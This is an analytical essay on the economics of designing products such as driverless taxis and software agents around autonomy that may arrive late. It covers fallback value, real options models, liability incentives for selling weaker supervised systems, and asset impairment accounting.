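# Fallback value of AI products when the promised autonomy never arrives

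## What firms bet on when they design for autonomy

Companies sometimes design a product around autonomy that does not exist yet, meaning a machine's ability to do a job without a person operating or watching it. They build a taxi with no place for a driver, lay out a warehouse for robots, or let go the staff who used to answer customers. They are betting that autonomy will come on time and give them a cheaper or better product than rivals who kept a place for people. If it comes late, the firm owns something it cannot use as planned.

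Tesla's two-seat taxi, the Cybercab, is an example of a bet on autonomy. *Exclusive excerpt from Walter Isaacson's latest book* (Isaacson, 2023) describes the meeting on August 18, 2022 at which the company argued over the car's controls. Most of the engineers wanted a steering wheel and pedals. Franz von Holzhausen, Tesla's chief designer, warned the chief executive, Elon Musk, that if its driving software was not ready, "we won't be able to put them on the road." He proposed small controls that Tesla could remove once the rules allowed it. Musk refused to build what he called a "halfway car".

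Such a taxi is probably worth less than an ordinary car if the software cannot drive it, because a driver takes one of its two seats and leaves room for only one passenger. The blog post *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026) makes this point and reports sightings of people driving Cybercabs fitted with controls in California. The software did arrive in at least one city. Tesla sent dozens of Cybercabs without steering wheels or pedals onto the streets of Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026, according to ABC News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service* (2026). But nobody at the 2022 meeting could have known that when they had to choose a design.

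### Fallback value

A product's fallback value is what the product and its assets would earn in their best available use if the promised autonomy does not arrive. A hypothetical example shows how this differs from other sums easily confused with it.

Suppose a firm has spent $600 million on a taxi with no steering wheel. The project would be worth $3 billion if the autonomy worked. If it doesn't, the firm could fit controls, hire drivers and clear $200 million, counting only future income and spending. Or it could close the project and sell the tooling, batteries and patents for $80 million. The fallback value is the larger of these two amounts, $200 million. The $80 million is the salvage value, which is what the assets are worth if the firm closes the product and sells them or reuses them elsewhere. The firm can always close the project, so the fallback value is never lower than the salvage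 value. If the service with drivers were expected to clear only $50 million, the firm would do better to sell the assets, and both values would be $80 million.

Neither figure includes the $600 million, which is a sunk cost, money already spent that no later decision can recover. A manager choosing between $200 million and $80 million should make the same choice whether the project had cost $6 million or $6 billion. The spending still affects the accounts, though. If the books value the assets at $500 million and they can earn only $200 million, the firm will eventually have to record a write-off, or impairment charge, of $300 million. No cash leaves the firm when it does this, but the write-off makes public a loss that happened earlier, so a manager may have reasons to delay it.

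Musk's taxi was a dedicated design, meaning it would be worth little unless autonomy arrived. Von Holzhausen's removable pedals would have made it a dual-use design, which also works with a human operator but costs more or performs less well. A firm can combine the two. According to Isaacson, in the months after the August meeting Tesla's executives persuaded Musk to accept a platform and assembly lines that could produce both the taxi and a $25,000 car with a steering wheel. The taxi would stay dedicated, but the factory, which accounts for a large part of the spending, would become dual-use. Electrek's *Tesla signals Cybercab might actually get a steering wheel* reports that Musk later cancelled the cheaper models because he believed autonomy would make them unnecessary. That decision lowered the fallback value of the whole programme, even though the taxi's design did not change.

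### The other meaning of "fallback", and the levels of automation

Automotive engineers use "fallback" in a different sense. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that most of the car industry uses, defines it as the response when the driving system fails or reaches the edge of the conditions it was built for. Either a person takes over the driving or brings the car to a safe stop, or the system makes the stop itself. Fallback value, by contrast, is about money. A taxi with no steering wheel could have excellent fallback in the SAE sense, pulling over safely every time a sensor fails, and still have almost no fallback value because it pulls over so often that nobody will pay to ride in it.

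The same standard sorts driving automation into six levels, of which three matter most for these bets:

- **Level 2:** the system steers and controls speed together, while a driver watches the road and steps in whenever necessary.
- **Level 3:** the system does all of the driving in certain conditions, and a person who need not watch must be ready to take over on request.
- **Level 4:** the system does all of the driving in certain conditions and also handles its own failures, so that anyone aboard is a passenger.

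A Level 2 car is a supervised system, which means it acts by itself but a person must watch it and step in when needed. A driverless system, in practice usually Level 4, has no person aboard who is responsible for watching or taking over.

An SAE International automation level describes the role the manufacturer assigns to the person, regardless of what that person actually does. A driver who stops watching the road is still the driver under SAE's definitions. A firm whose software is not good enough for Level 4 can therefore sell much the same software as Level 2 and make the customer responsible for watching the road.

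A person in the car can take over only if it has controls. The standard separates the "dual-mode" vehicle, which can make whole trips either driverless or with a driver, from the "dedicated" vehicle, which is meant to run driverless on every trip and may have no wheel or pedals. These categories match dual-use and dedicated design fairly well. A car without controls can fall back only on a remote operator, a person who helps or controls a machine from a distance when it cannot cope alone. The 2021 edition allows for a Level 3 dedicated vehicle in which the person who takes over is remote.

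For software agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with some independence, the matching distinction is whether a person approves each step, a person watches and can step in, or nobody watches. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the lowest level, the agent may suggest actions but carries out none until the user agrees. A collaborator sees all of the agent's work and can take it over at any time. The name "approver" can mislead, because a user at that fourth level does not approve every step and, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), has to act only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot resolve. At the highest level, an observer can watch, but the agent makes all the decisions.

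Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, because a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action. If so, the downgrade is even cheaper in software than in a car, since an approval button needs no new hardware. But there may be no one to press it. A company that dismissed its support staff because it expected an agent to work unattended has to hire people again before it can offer a supervised version. In such a firm, the program may work with or without supervision, but the organisation around it was designed only for autonomy.

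### What a firm can do when autonomy is late

A firm can keep spending while it waits for autonomy to arrive. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had no conventional cars in its fleet in 2024, and its chief executive, Aicha Evans, told a conference that if a vehicle needs manual interaction, "this is not a robo-taxi" (Mathews, 2024, *GM-owned Cruise has lost interest in cars without steering wheels*).

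If the promised autonomy never arrives, a firm can instead sell a weaker system that needs more human supervision or works in fewer conditions. Tesla's chair, Robin Denholm, left room for this in 2025 when she said the Cybercab could have a steering wheel and pedals if it had to, according to Electrek.

If autonomy never arrives, a firm can reuse the parts it developed. When General Motors stopped funding robotaxis at its Cruise unit in December 2024, it said it would combine Cruise's technical team with its own and concentrate on driver assistance, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*.

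Or it can close, as Ford and Volkswagen did in October 2022 with Argo AI, the self-driving company that they owned together.

Ford closed Argo AI and, in the same announcement, turned to driver-assistance systems that people must monitor, according to CBS News' *Ford disbands Argo AI autonomous vehicle unit, posts loss*. Whether that counts as a weaker system depends on what the firm had promised and to whom. A car buyer who never expected more than driver assistance gets what he paid for. But someone who paid for a car that would one day drive itself has to supervise it in the meantime, and may be tempted to treat it as if it could already drive itself.

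### Never, or only too late for this firm

Ford's decision to leave was mostly about how long it should keep funding the work. On the company's earnings call, in the transcript that Equibles (2022) published, management said it still believed in Level 4, but that the industry had invested an estimated $100 billion or more in the idea and no one had found a profitable business model at scale. Argo had also failed to attract more investors, according to Courthouse News. Ford's chief executive, quoted by Fortune (2022), called profitable full autonomy at scale "a long way off" and thought Ford might not need to create the technology itself. Ford also had some doubts about the engineering, and its technology chief, Doug Field, thought self-driving cars still needed a breakthrough.

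Four years later, according to ABC News, Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, had more than 4,000 cars running without safety drivers in 14 cities, and Tesla had more than 200. So cars can drive without safety drivers, but these counts don't show whether the business is profitable, which was Ford's main worry.

The salvage value of a firm's assets depends on whether autonomy fails for the whole industry or only for that firm. If the technology fails, every dedicated vehicle in the industry loses its purpose at once, and there are hardly any buyers. If a rival achieves autonomy after the firm has run out of money or patience, salvage value can stay fairly high, because the rival may want the firm's engineers or vehicles, or may license its software to the firm. The weaker system does worse in this second case, since a taxi with a paid driver has to compete with taxis that have none.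 General Motors gave "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market" as one of its reasons for leaving.

Law can also delay autonomy, so a vehicle built only for driverless use can sit idle even if its software works. Mathews reports that before Cruise closed its robotaxi business, General Motors chief executive Mary Barra said its Origin, which had no steering wheel, would need "legislative change". The US road-safety regulator opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the Cybercab on the day rides began, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

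### The argument in five premises

The worry about these bets is that they push firms into selling systems that are less safe than they should be. Spelled out, it rests on five premises:

1. Firms choose designs that are worth far less without autonomy.
2. Autonomy comes late, or not at all, for that firm.
3. Managers would rather sell a weaker system than record the loss.
4. The weaker system is less safe than the realistic alternatives.
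5. The firm bears too little of the harm to correct this.

The third premise is plausible but hard to establish. It relies on escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing project because of what has already been put in. But selling a weaker system isn't enough to show that a firm is doing this. In the invented case above, selling rides with a driver brings in $200 million and closing brings in $80 million, so a manager would sell rides even without knowing about the $600 million. Evidence for the premise has to come from firms that sold the weaker system when closing was worth more to them, or that would have closed but for the write-off. Some firms do take the loss, as General Motors did in the second quarter of 2024, when it lost $600 million on the Origin and moved its self-driving work to the ordinary Chevrolet Bolt, according to Automotive Dive.

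The fifth premise, externalised harm, can lead to bad decisions even without the third. It means that part of the cost of accidents falls on people other than the firm that caused them. Suppose the $200 million service causes $150 million more in such costs than the alternatives would. The firm still prefers to keep it running, because closing is worth only $80 million to the firm. Counting everyone, the service is worth only $50 million, so closing would have been better. The firm makes this choice because it does not pay for most of the harm it causes, even though no manager is attached to past spending or afraid of a write-off.

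The fourth premise depends heavily on what counts as "realistic alternatives". A supervised car may be more dangerous than a mature driverless one but still safer than the same person driving an old car unaided. If the driverless car isn't available, comparing the supervised car with it does little to show whether selling the supervised car causes harm.

The first and third premises are also in some tension. A firm can sell a weaker system only if its product is still usable without full autonomy, and the more the design depends on autonomy, the less usable it will be. If no person can drive a taxi, its maker has to wait, refit it or close. The maker of a car designed to work equally well with or without a driver has little loss to hide if autonomy fails. The pressure that the argument describes should be strongest between these cases, where the design has lost most of its value but a modest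 refit, or a change in the instructions to the driver, would still put it on the road. When Musk rejected a design that a person could also drive in 2022, he increased the potential loss from being wrong about autonomy, and also removed the easiest way to sell a supervised Cybercab if he was wrong.

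## Models of the design choice made before autonomy arrives

Whether Musk was right to reject a steering wheel in 2022 depends on how likely autonomy looked at the time and how much the controls would have cost. Economists analyse such choices with the theory of real options. A financial option is a right, but not an obligation, to buy or sell something at a fixed price. A real option is a similar right to start a business project later, expand it or shut it down. It is valuable when the firm will learn more before it must decide.

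### The value of waiting and of being able to stop

Business schools usually teach managers to invest when a project's expected income, discounted to today, is at least as large as its cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, shows that this rule fails when a firm can't get its money back and could have waited. In his example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now has an expected gain of $300. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the expected gain is worth $386 today. Waiting gives up the first year's sale but avoids paying $800 for a factory that would be worth only $550 if the price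 fell.

Under the ordinary rule, the firm should build the factory today if the chance of a price rise is above 0.2. If it also counts the value of being able to wait, that chance must be above 0.88. A manager who mistakes an even chance for a near certainty will therefore build too early, even though building today satisfies the ordinary rule.

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, work out when to invest in a project whose value fluctuates continuously. With reasonable numbers, it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. They also model the chance that the opportunity suddenly disappears, for instance because someone else launches a better product. The higher that chance, the less valuable it is to wait.

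This matters only because the firm usually can't get its money back. Pindyck explains that most equipment suits only one firm or one industry. If demand for steel falls, the owner of a steel plant can sell only to other steel companies, which face the same fall in demand. A taxi with no steering wheel would be similarly hard to resell if autonomy failed across the industry.

A firm can also limit its losses by stopping a project. Myers and Majd (1983), in *Calculating abandonment value using option pricing theory*, applied financial option pricing to this choice. Trigeorgis, in *Real Options*, explains it as a put option, a right to sell at a fixed price, which here is the fallback value the firm can take instead of carrying on as planned. General-purpose equipment has a higher fallback value than specialised equipment, and Trigeorgis argues that a firm should be willing to pay extra for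 technology that can switch between uses. In *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, Abel, Dixit, Eberly and Pindyck show that the option to disinvest generally raises the incentive to invest now, while the option to expand later lowers it.

The reasoning is more reliable than any exact option value it produces. The standard pricing method needs a traded asset whose price moves with the project's value, and Pindyck warns that a new product unlike any existing one may have no such asset. Borison (2003), in *Real Options Analysis*, criticizes the various methods for making different and even contradictory assumptions, which their proponents often don't spell out. Anyone pricing a bet on autonomy must start with someone's estimate of the chance that it arrives.

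### A dedicated and a dual-use design compared

Suppose a firm can build either of two versions of a product. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars. The returns are the firm's own, so they leave out harm to others.

| Design | Cost | Return if autonomy arrives | Return if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | 100 | 400 | 10 |
| Dual-use | 120 | 340 | 90 |

Let *p* be the chance that autonomy arrives for this firm, in time to be useful. The expected value of each design, after paying for it, is:

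- **Dedicated:** 400*p* + 10(1 − *p*) − 100 = 390*p* − 90
- **Dual-use:** 340*p* + 90(1 − *p*) − 120 = 250*p* − 30

The two designs are worth the same when 140*p* = 60, so the dedicated design is worth more only if *p* is above about 0.43. It earns 80 more than the dual-use design if autonomy arrives (300 against 220) and loses 60 more if it doesn't (90 against 30). The dual-use design breaks even at a much lower *p*, 0.12 instead of 0.23, because its fallback limits the loss. A firm with a good fallback can therefore reasonably start on weaker evidence.

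Suppose the true chance that autonomy arrives is 0.3, but the firm's managers believe it is 0.6. They choose the dedicated design because they value it at 144 and the dual-use design at 120. At the true chance, the dedicated design is worth only 27 and the dual-use design 45, so their mistake costs the firm 18 on average. In the seven cases out of ten where autonomy doesn't arrive, the firm has a product with a fallback value of 10 instead of 90.

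Overconfidence does this damage only if it raises the estimate from below 0.43 to above it. Managers who estimate 0.9 when the true value is 0.6 still correctly choose the dedicated design. If they estimate 0.4 when the true value is 0.1, they make a different mistake and build the dual-use design when they should build nothing.

An industry can end up with badly chosen dedicated designs even if its managers are not overconfident on average. For example, five firms might each face a true 0.3 chance that autonomy arrives, and estimate that chance at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The average estimate is right, but only the firm that estimated 0.5 builds a dedicated design, and its estimate is too high. We should therefore expect many of the firms that bet hardest on autonomy to have overestimated its chances, because high estimates lead firms to make that bet.

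Delay also hurts the dedicated design more than the dual-use one. Suppose autonomy comes several years late, cutting the dedicated design's return from 400 to 300. The dual-use design's return falls only from 340 to 320, because it can work with human operators in the meantime. Both designs then net 200 if autonomy arrives, and the dual-use design still loses less if it never does, so no value of *p* would justify the dedicated design. A manager who is quite sure that autonomy will come some day may still have no good reason to build a product that needs it next year.

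The firm might also wait until it knows whether autonomy works, and build the dedicated design only if it does. If waiting didn't reduce the firm's gain, this would always be the best plan, worth 300*p*. If rivals would take most of the market in the meantime, leaving the firm only 120 to gain, waiting is worth 120*p* and is the best choice when *p* is below about 0.23. The dual-use design is best when *p* is between 0.23 and 0.43, and the dedicated design is best above 0.43.

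### Tewari's model: deploy, pilot or wait

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) studies a similar choice for companies adopting AI. A company can deploy a system in full now, run a pilot, or wait. In each period, a working system earns an amount proportional to *k* × *m*, where *k* is the company's ability to use AI (its data, skills and procedures) and *m* is the quality of the available technology.

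A company that deploys now pays the full cost, starts earning immediately and learns by running the system. A company that runs a pilot pays a small cost and earns nothing yet, but its *k* goes up, and in the next period it can see how far the technology has come before deciding whether to deploy. A company that waits can make the same decision in the next period, but it pays nothing and learns nothing in the meantime.

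Deploying early has the drawback that the installed system may not benefit fully from later progress. If today's technology is *m*₀ and the next period's is *M*, a system installed today will perform in the next period as though the technology were at

*m*₀ + ρ(*M* − *m*₀).

The parameter ρ (rho) is the share, from 0 to 1, of later progress that the installed system captures without a new round of spending. At 0 the company keeps today's technology, and at 1 it gets every improvement.

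Tewari illustrates the model with invented numbers: today's technology is worth 1, full deployment costs 2 and a pilot costs 0.12. The last three columns below show the value of each choice.

| Expected future technology | ρ | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

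When ρ is 0.2, a company that deploys now captures only a fifth of any later improvement in the technology, while a company that waits can buy all of it. Raising the expected future technology from 1.8 to 2.4 adds 0.114 to the value of deploying now, but 0.146 to the value of waiting and 0.609 to the value of piloting. Better news about AI therefore makes AI more valuable but also strengthens the case for not committing to it yet.

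Faster progress favours waiting over deploying now whenever *k* times the chance that deployment will be profitable later is greater than ρ times the *k* of a company that has already deployed. With Tewari's numbers and a ρ of 0.2, a chance of more than one in four is enough. With a ρ of 0.9, the condition can never hold, so faster progress strengthens the case for deploying now over waiting. In the model, the lowest ρ at which deploying now is the best choice is about 0.48 when the expected future technology is 1.8 and about 0.73 when it is 2.4.

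If uncertainty about the technology increases but the average outcome stays the same, the value of piloting and waiting rises, because the company can still decline to deploy after bad news. The value of deploying now doesn't change. A pilot is better than waiting only if what the company learns from it will still be useful with the next generation of models and is worth more than the pilot costs.

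ρ is a different thing from fallback value. A taxi with no steering wheel could have a high ρ, if its maker can easily replace the computer and the software, and still be nearly worthless without autonomy. Tewari's companies are also better off than the maker of such a taxi, because their systems earn 0.8 in the first period with the technology that already exists. A product that needs autonomy to work at all would earn nothing in that period. If one takes away the 0.8, deploying now is worse than piloting or waiting in all four rows of the table. A dual-use product could keep some of that early income by working with people.

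Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, which invests mainly in AI and business software, and discloses that the firm may hold investments whose value these questions affect. The model is purely theoretical and leaves out financing, so a company can always afford to wait. It also leaves out strategic competition between firms, except in an extension that subtracts a fixed cost from the value of piloting and waiting. These omissions probably make delay look better than it is for a start-up that is running out of money or has rivals close behind. Tewari also notes that managers' incentives and accounting treatment might change the ranking. Both are central to the worry that firms sell weaker systems to avoid a write-off.

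### Why partial automation may be the cheapest lasting arrangement

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a product that still needs people may not always be the disappointing outcome it is in the example of the two designs. Making an AI system fairly accurate can be cheap, but each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. At some point the next improvement costs more than the human work it would save. A firm minimises its costs by stopping there and having people do the rest, even if it could automate the whole task.

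One model measures the human work saved by treating a task as the removal of uncertainty. Sorting an image into one of eight equally likely categories is equivalent to answering three yes-or-no questions. A system that narrows the eight categories to two has answered two of those questions, so it saves about two-thirds of the work. The full calculation also allows for the mistakes human workers normally make, so the system only has to match their accuracy.

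They then trained an image-recognition model under 80 combinations of task difficulty, amount of data and model size to find out how much data and computing accuracy requires. For a task with two categories, a small training effort saved 80% of the human work. A model 20 times as large, with four times the data and five times the training steps, saved 91%. For a task with 500 categories, the same increase took the saving from 35% to 75%.

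Li and colleagues applied these results to 420 visual tasks in the American economy, such as checking luggage at airports. They surveyed 3,778 people, whom they describe as domain experts, about the accuracy each task requires. The respondents were adults recruited on the online platform Prolific who had at least two years of work experience and said they knew the occupation. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to estimate how complex each task was, and five researchers checked the estimates.

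If each firm had to build its own system, automation would be worthwhile for about 11% of the pay that goes to this visual work. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of that and full automation for 2.4. For the other 89%, leaving the work to people is cheapest. The survey dates from late 2023 and the cost figures come from 2024 work by Svanberg and colleagues, so cheaper AI has probably raised the 11% figure since then.

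The result is very different when many firms share a system. If one system served the whole economy, full automation would be cheapest for 95.8% of the pay, because many users would share the cost of the last improvements. The findings therefore support partial automation for a firm that builds a tool for its own use, but they support it much less for a company that hopes to sell one driving system for millions of cars or one software agent to thousands of businesses. The model suggests full automation is worth paying for if such a company survives long enough to reach that scale.

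The model also assumes that each gain in accuracy saves a proportional amount of labour. This is realistic when people can take the hard cases and leave the rest to the system. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on customer support. A system that handles 80% of requests costs $1 million and leaves $2 million of human work, for a total of $3 million. A system that handles 99% costs $5 million and leaves $100,000 of human work, for a total of $5.1 million. The company should buy the first system and permanently keep some of its staff.

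A taxi driver who must watch the road for the whole trip costs as much when the software does 99% of the driving as when it does half. The firm saves almost nothing on labour until it can take the driver out of the car or have one remote operator look after many cars. In a private car, the driver is unpaid and would be there anyway, so software that makes the drive less tiring is worth something to them long before it can work alone.

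A supervised product may be the better product rather than a failure. This is likely where people and the machine can divide the work into separate parts, or where the buyer would be present anyway. It is a poor substitute where the whole business plan depended on no longer paying someone to do the work.

### The case for a dedicated design

The simplest argument for a dedicated design is that it costs less per unit. Leaving out the steering wheel, pedals and driver's seat saves money on every vehicle and frees space for other uses. If controls add $1,000 to each vehicle, they cost $10 million over 10,000 vehicles and $1 billion over a million. Tewari points out that flexibility has drawbacks in software too, since building a system from replaceable parts can make it slower, more complicated and more expensive. The model doesn't include these drawbacks.

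But a firm can sometimes change its design later. Under von Holzhausen's proposal, Tesla would have paid for controls only on the cars it built before controls became unnecessary. Changing the design later works less well when autonomy affects the whole layout, as in a warehouse whose aisles are too narrow for people.

A dedicated design also helps a firm focus. Engineers don't have to design the handover between person and machine, and managers can't quietly move staff to the version that sells today. This focus could make autonomy more likely to arrive, which would raise the value of the dedicated design. In the earlier example, the dual-use design is worth 45 when *p* is 0.3 for a firm that builds it. The dedicated design would be worth more if building it raised *p* above about 0.35. Five percentage points is a small gain to expect from a more determined team, and this is probably the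 best argument for giving up the fallback.

It is hard to know whether the effect is real, though. A determined firm still can't do much about a regulator's timetable or an unsolved research problem. A dual-use product may even raise *p*, since a firm that puts vehicles on the road early with drivers earns money and gains experience that a firm waiting for autonomy does not. The danger that a rival enters the market first doesn't favour a dedicated design either. Pindyck lists it as a reason not to wait, but either design lets a firm stop waiting, and the dual-use one can go on sale sooner.

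A dedicated design can also show investors and engineers that managers believe autonomy is close, which any firm could announce without believing it. In the example, managers who privately put *p* at 0.2 expect to lose 12 on the dedicated design and gain 20 on the dual-use one, so imitating the believers would cost them 32. Managers who put *p* at 0.7 expect to gain 183 from the dedicated design and 145 from the dual-use one, so they would choose the dedicated design anyway. The choice is therefore informative unless the money and talent it attracts are worth more than 32 to managers who doubt that autonomy is close.

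Investors learn from the signal how confident the managers are. Managers who put their chances at 0.7 when the true probability is 0.3 send the same signal as managers who estimate 0.7 correctly, so investors who respond to it may give the most money to the firms that most overestimate their chances.

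## Models of the choice between a weaker system and a write-off

In the example of the two designs, a firm spent $100 million on the dedicated version, which had a fallback value of $10 million. That figure assumed the firm would shut the product down and sell what it could. But the firm may have a more profitable choice that is much worse for everyone else.

### Close it, make it safe or sell it as it is

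Suppose the firm can turn its failed product into a weaker system that a person supervises, and that sales would bring in $60 million after running costs (all figures are invented). Making the system safe would cost another $55 million for work such as testing and installing equipment to check that the supervisor is paying attention. Accidents would then cost $5 million, which the firm would pay. Without that work, accidents would cost $100 million, of which the firm would pay $40 million and other people $60 million.

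| Choice | Income | Safety work | Harm | Left for the firm | Left for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Sell with the safety work | 60 | 55 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sell without it | 60 | 0 | 100 | 20 | −40 |

A firm that considers only its own returns sells the unsafe version, because 20 is more than 10. Society loses 40 instead of gaining 10, because others bear the harm. The $100 million already spent does not affect the choice.

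The 100 includes only harm beyond what customers would have caused anyway. In the table, the product is also worth exactly its price to customers. If they valued it at 50 more than its price, the unsafe version would be as good for society as closing.

The firm would close if it had to pay for more than half of the harm, because the unsafe version would then leave it with less than the 10 it could get for its assets. It would also close if its assets fetched 30. A rival that wants to buy a failed firm's vehicles or hire its engineers can therefore unintentionally make the public safer by raising the amount the firm gets if it closes.

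If the safety work cost 20 instead of 55, the safe version would leave the firm 35, so the firm would sell it. The firm prefers the safe version to the unsafe one whenever the work costs less than 35, but society is better off with the safe version than with closing whenever the work costs less than 45. When the cost is between 35 and 45, the firm skips safety work that would have been worth doing.

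In the original example, banning the unsafe version would not lead the firm to produce the safe one, because the firm would compare 0 with 10 and close.

Being able to sell the unsafe version also encourages the firm to take a bigger risk at the start. With 20 in place of 10 as the return if autonomy doesn't arrive, the dedicated design is worth

400*p* + 20(1 − *p*) − 100 = 380*p* − 80,

where *p* is again the chance that autonomy arrives in time. The dual-use design is still worth 250*p* − 30, so the dedicated design wins when *p* is above about 0.38, instead of 0.43. If the firm had to count society's loss of 40 as its own, the dedicated design would win only above about 0.58.

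A firm that puts *p* at 0.4 builds the dedicated design, which is worth 72 to the firm, against 70 for the dual-use design. The dedicated design is worth only 36 to everyone combined, while the dual-use design is still worth 70 if it causes no extra harm. In that case, the firm gains 2 from its choice, and the combined value falls by 34.

### Paying for one more try

The firm might not have to give up on autonomy yet. Suppose it can pay another 15 for a 5% chance that autonomy arrives and brings in 400, and can still close for 10 if it fails. Ignoring interest, this is worth

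0.05 × 400 + 0.95 × 10 − 15 = 14.5.

That is more than the 10 from closing now, so a manager who continues after one failure may be making a sensible choice, even though the next attempt will probably fail too. If the firm could sell the unsafe version after a failed attempt, trying again would be worth 24, more than the 20 from selling that version today.

Trying again is better than closing if the chance of success is above about 3.8%, but at 3% it is worth only 6.7. Nobody can estimate the chance of an engineering breakthrough precisely enough to distinguish 3% from 3.8%. An outsider who sees a firm spend another 15 therefore usually can't tell whether this is escalation of commitment or a reasonable bet.

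The firm may also be right to make the same bet many times. If the chance of success stayed at 5%, the firm should pay every year. After ten years it would have spent 150, with a 60% chance of having nothing to show for it. But ten failures should make its managers doubt that the chance is still 5%, and that doubt is a much better reason to stop than the 150 already spent.

### Why a firm may pay for only part of the harm

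A firm may not have enough money to pay for all the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models people and firms in this position. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, since they can't lose more than they have.

The 40 in the example could be the firm's expected payment for an accident, in millions of dollars. Suppose that without the safety work there is a 10% chance of a $1 billion accident. The expected harm is $100 million, but if the firm has only $400 million, its expected payment is $40 million.

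Shavell shows that such a firm can act against society's interests in two ways. It may take up an activity it should have left alone, as when a utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. It may also take too little care. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the accidents it causes however careful it was. In the model, a firm with very few assets takes no care under this rule, and richer firms take more.

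A negligence rule gives a firm a stronger incentive to be careful than strict liability does, because the firm pays only if it took less than proper care, and doing the safety work therefore removes its liability completely. In the example, the firm would prefer the safe version to the unsafe one if the work cost less than 40 under a negligence rule, or less than 35 under strict liability. Neither rule would make it prefer the safe version at a cost of 55.

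Firms that can't pay for the harm they cause also have little reason to buy insurance. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses the injurer would never have had to pay. The law can require firms to hold insurance or a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that either requirement may improve firms' decisions but may also shut out some small firms that ought to operate. Compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful if the insurer can observe how careful they are, and less careful if it can't. An insurer can easily check whether a car has a camera facing the driver, but would find it much harder to judge whether the firm tested its software enough.

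Shavell's explanation fits a start-up better than a large carmaker, which can pay for almost any crash. But even a rich firm may avoid paying, for example if victims can't show that its software caused an accident. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who can't pay from injurers whom nobody catches.

With a supervised system, the firm can also blame the supervisor. A carmaker that moves from Level 3 to Level 2 probably passes some of the legal risk to the driver. Selling a weaker system may therefore reduce the share of the harm that the firm pays for. In the example, a firm that would have paid for 60% of the harm with a driverless system might pay for 40% with a supervised one, which would be enough to make it sell instead of close.

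### Why a sunk loss still affects managers

Managers' attachment to past spending can change the decision when closing would be more profitable. Suppose again that closing brings in 30 and the unsafe version leaves the firm 20. Managers who would give up more than 10 of the company's money to avoid admitting failure would sell the unsafe version anyway.

Managers might keep a weaker product on sale to protect their careers. Closing it would suggest to the board and future employers that the people who chose its design were probably wrong, while keeping it on sale leaves the question open. Managers get most of the benefit of this delay, and shareholders bear most of the cost. A manager who expects to leave soon can also hope that a successor will have to announce the loss. The successor may be happy to do so early, while the blame still clearly falls on the previous manager.

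Lenders can add to the pressure to avoid a write-off. A loan agreement may require a company's assets, as valued in its accounts, to exceed its debts by a set amount. A large write-off could break that condition, and the lender might then demand repayment or charge more interest.

Debt also makes shareholders more willing to gamble. Suppose the firm has 15 in cash, owes 50 and could get 10 by closing. If it closes, the lenders receive all 25 and the shareholders get nothing. If it instead spends the cash on a 2% chance of 400, the shareholders have a 2% chance of keeping 350, which is worth 7 on average. The lenders' expected payment falls to 10.8. The gamble lowers the total expected value from 25 to 17.8, but the shareholders still prefer it because limited liability protects them from further loss. Economists call this risk-shifting. People whom the product might injure are in a similar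 position to the lenders, but they never agreed to the risk and receive no interest for bearing it.

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that it is often rational to take past spending into account because of information, reputation, or limits on money and time. A firm that has spent $100 million on driving software may be much closer to finishing than one that has spent nothing. Its suppliers may refuse to make specialised parts if it is known for abandoning projects. If it has used up most of its money, it may be unable to start again with a better design, so finishing the old one may be its best remaining choice.

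Past spending can also be a reason to stop. If the firm expected $100 million to solve the problem and it didn't, the problem is probably harder than the firm thought.

*Mnemonomics* (2011) explains the sunk-cost bias by limited memory. People who no longer remember why they started a project can treat the amount they spent as a sign that they had good reasons. That inference makes sense for a forgetful person, but less so for a company that still has the original forecasts on file.

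### How the accounting rules treat keeping and closing

Managers can avoid a write-off only as far as the accounting rules allow. *Accounting for the Impairment or Disposal of Long-Lived Assets* (2001), from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, set the American rule for assets such as factories, tooling and vehicles, but not for software developed for sale, which has its own standard. The current code, ASC 360, keeps the same impairment test, which Deloitte's *Overview of the Accounting and Reporting for Long-Lived Assets and Discontinued Operations* quotes.

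A firm that intends to keep an asset tests its value only when something suggests a problem, such as a regulator's adverse decision or costs far above the original plan. The firm adds up the cash it expects from using the asset and eventually disposing of it, without discounting later income. If the total is at least as large as the asset's book value, the firm records no loss. Otherwise, it writes off any amount by which the book value exceeds the asset's fair value, which is what a willing buyer would pay outside a forced sale.

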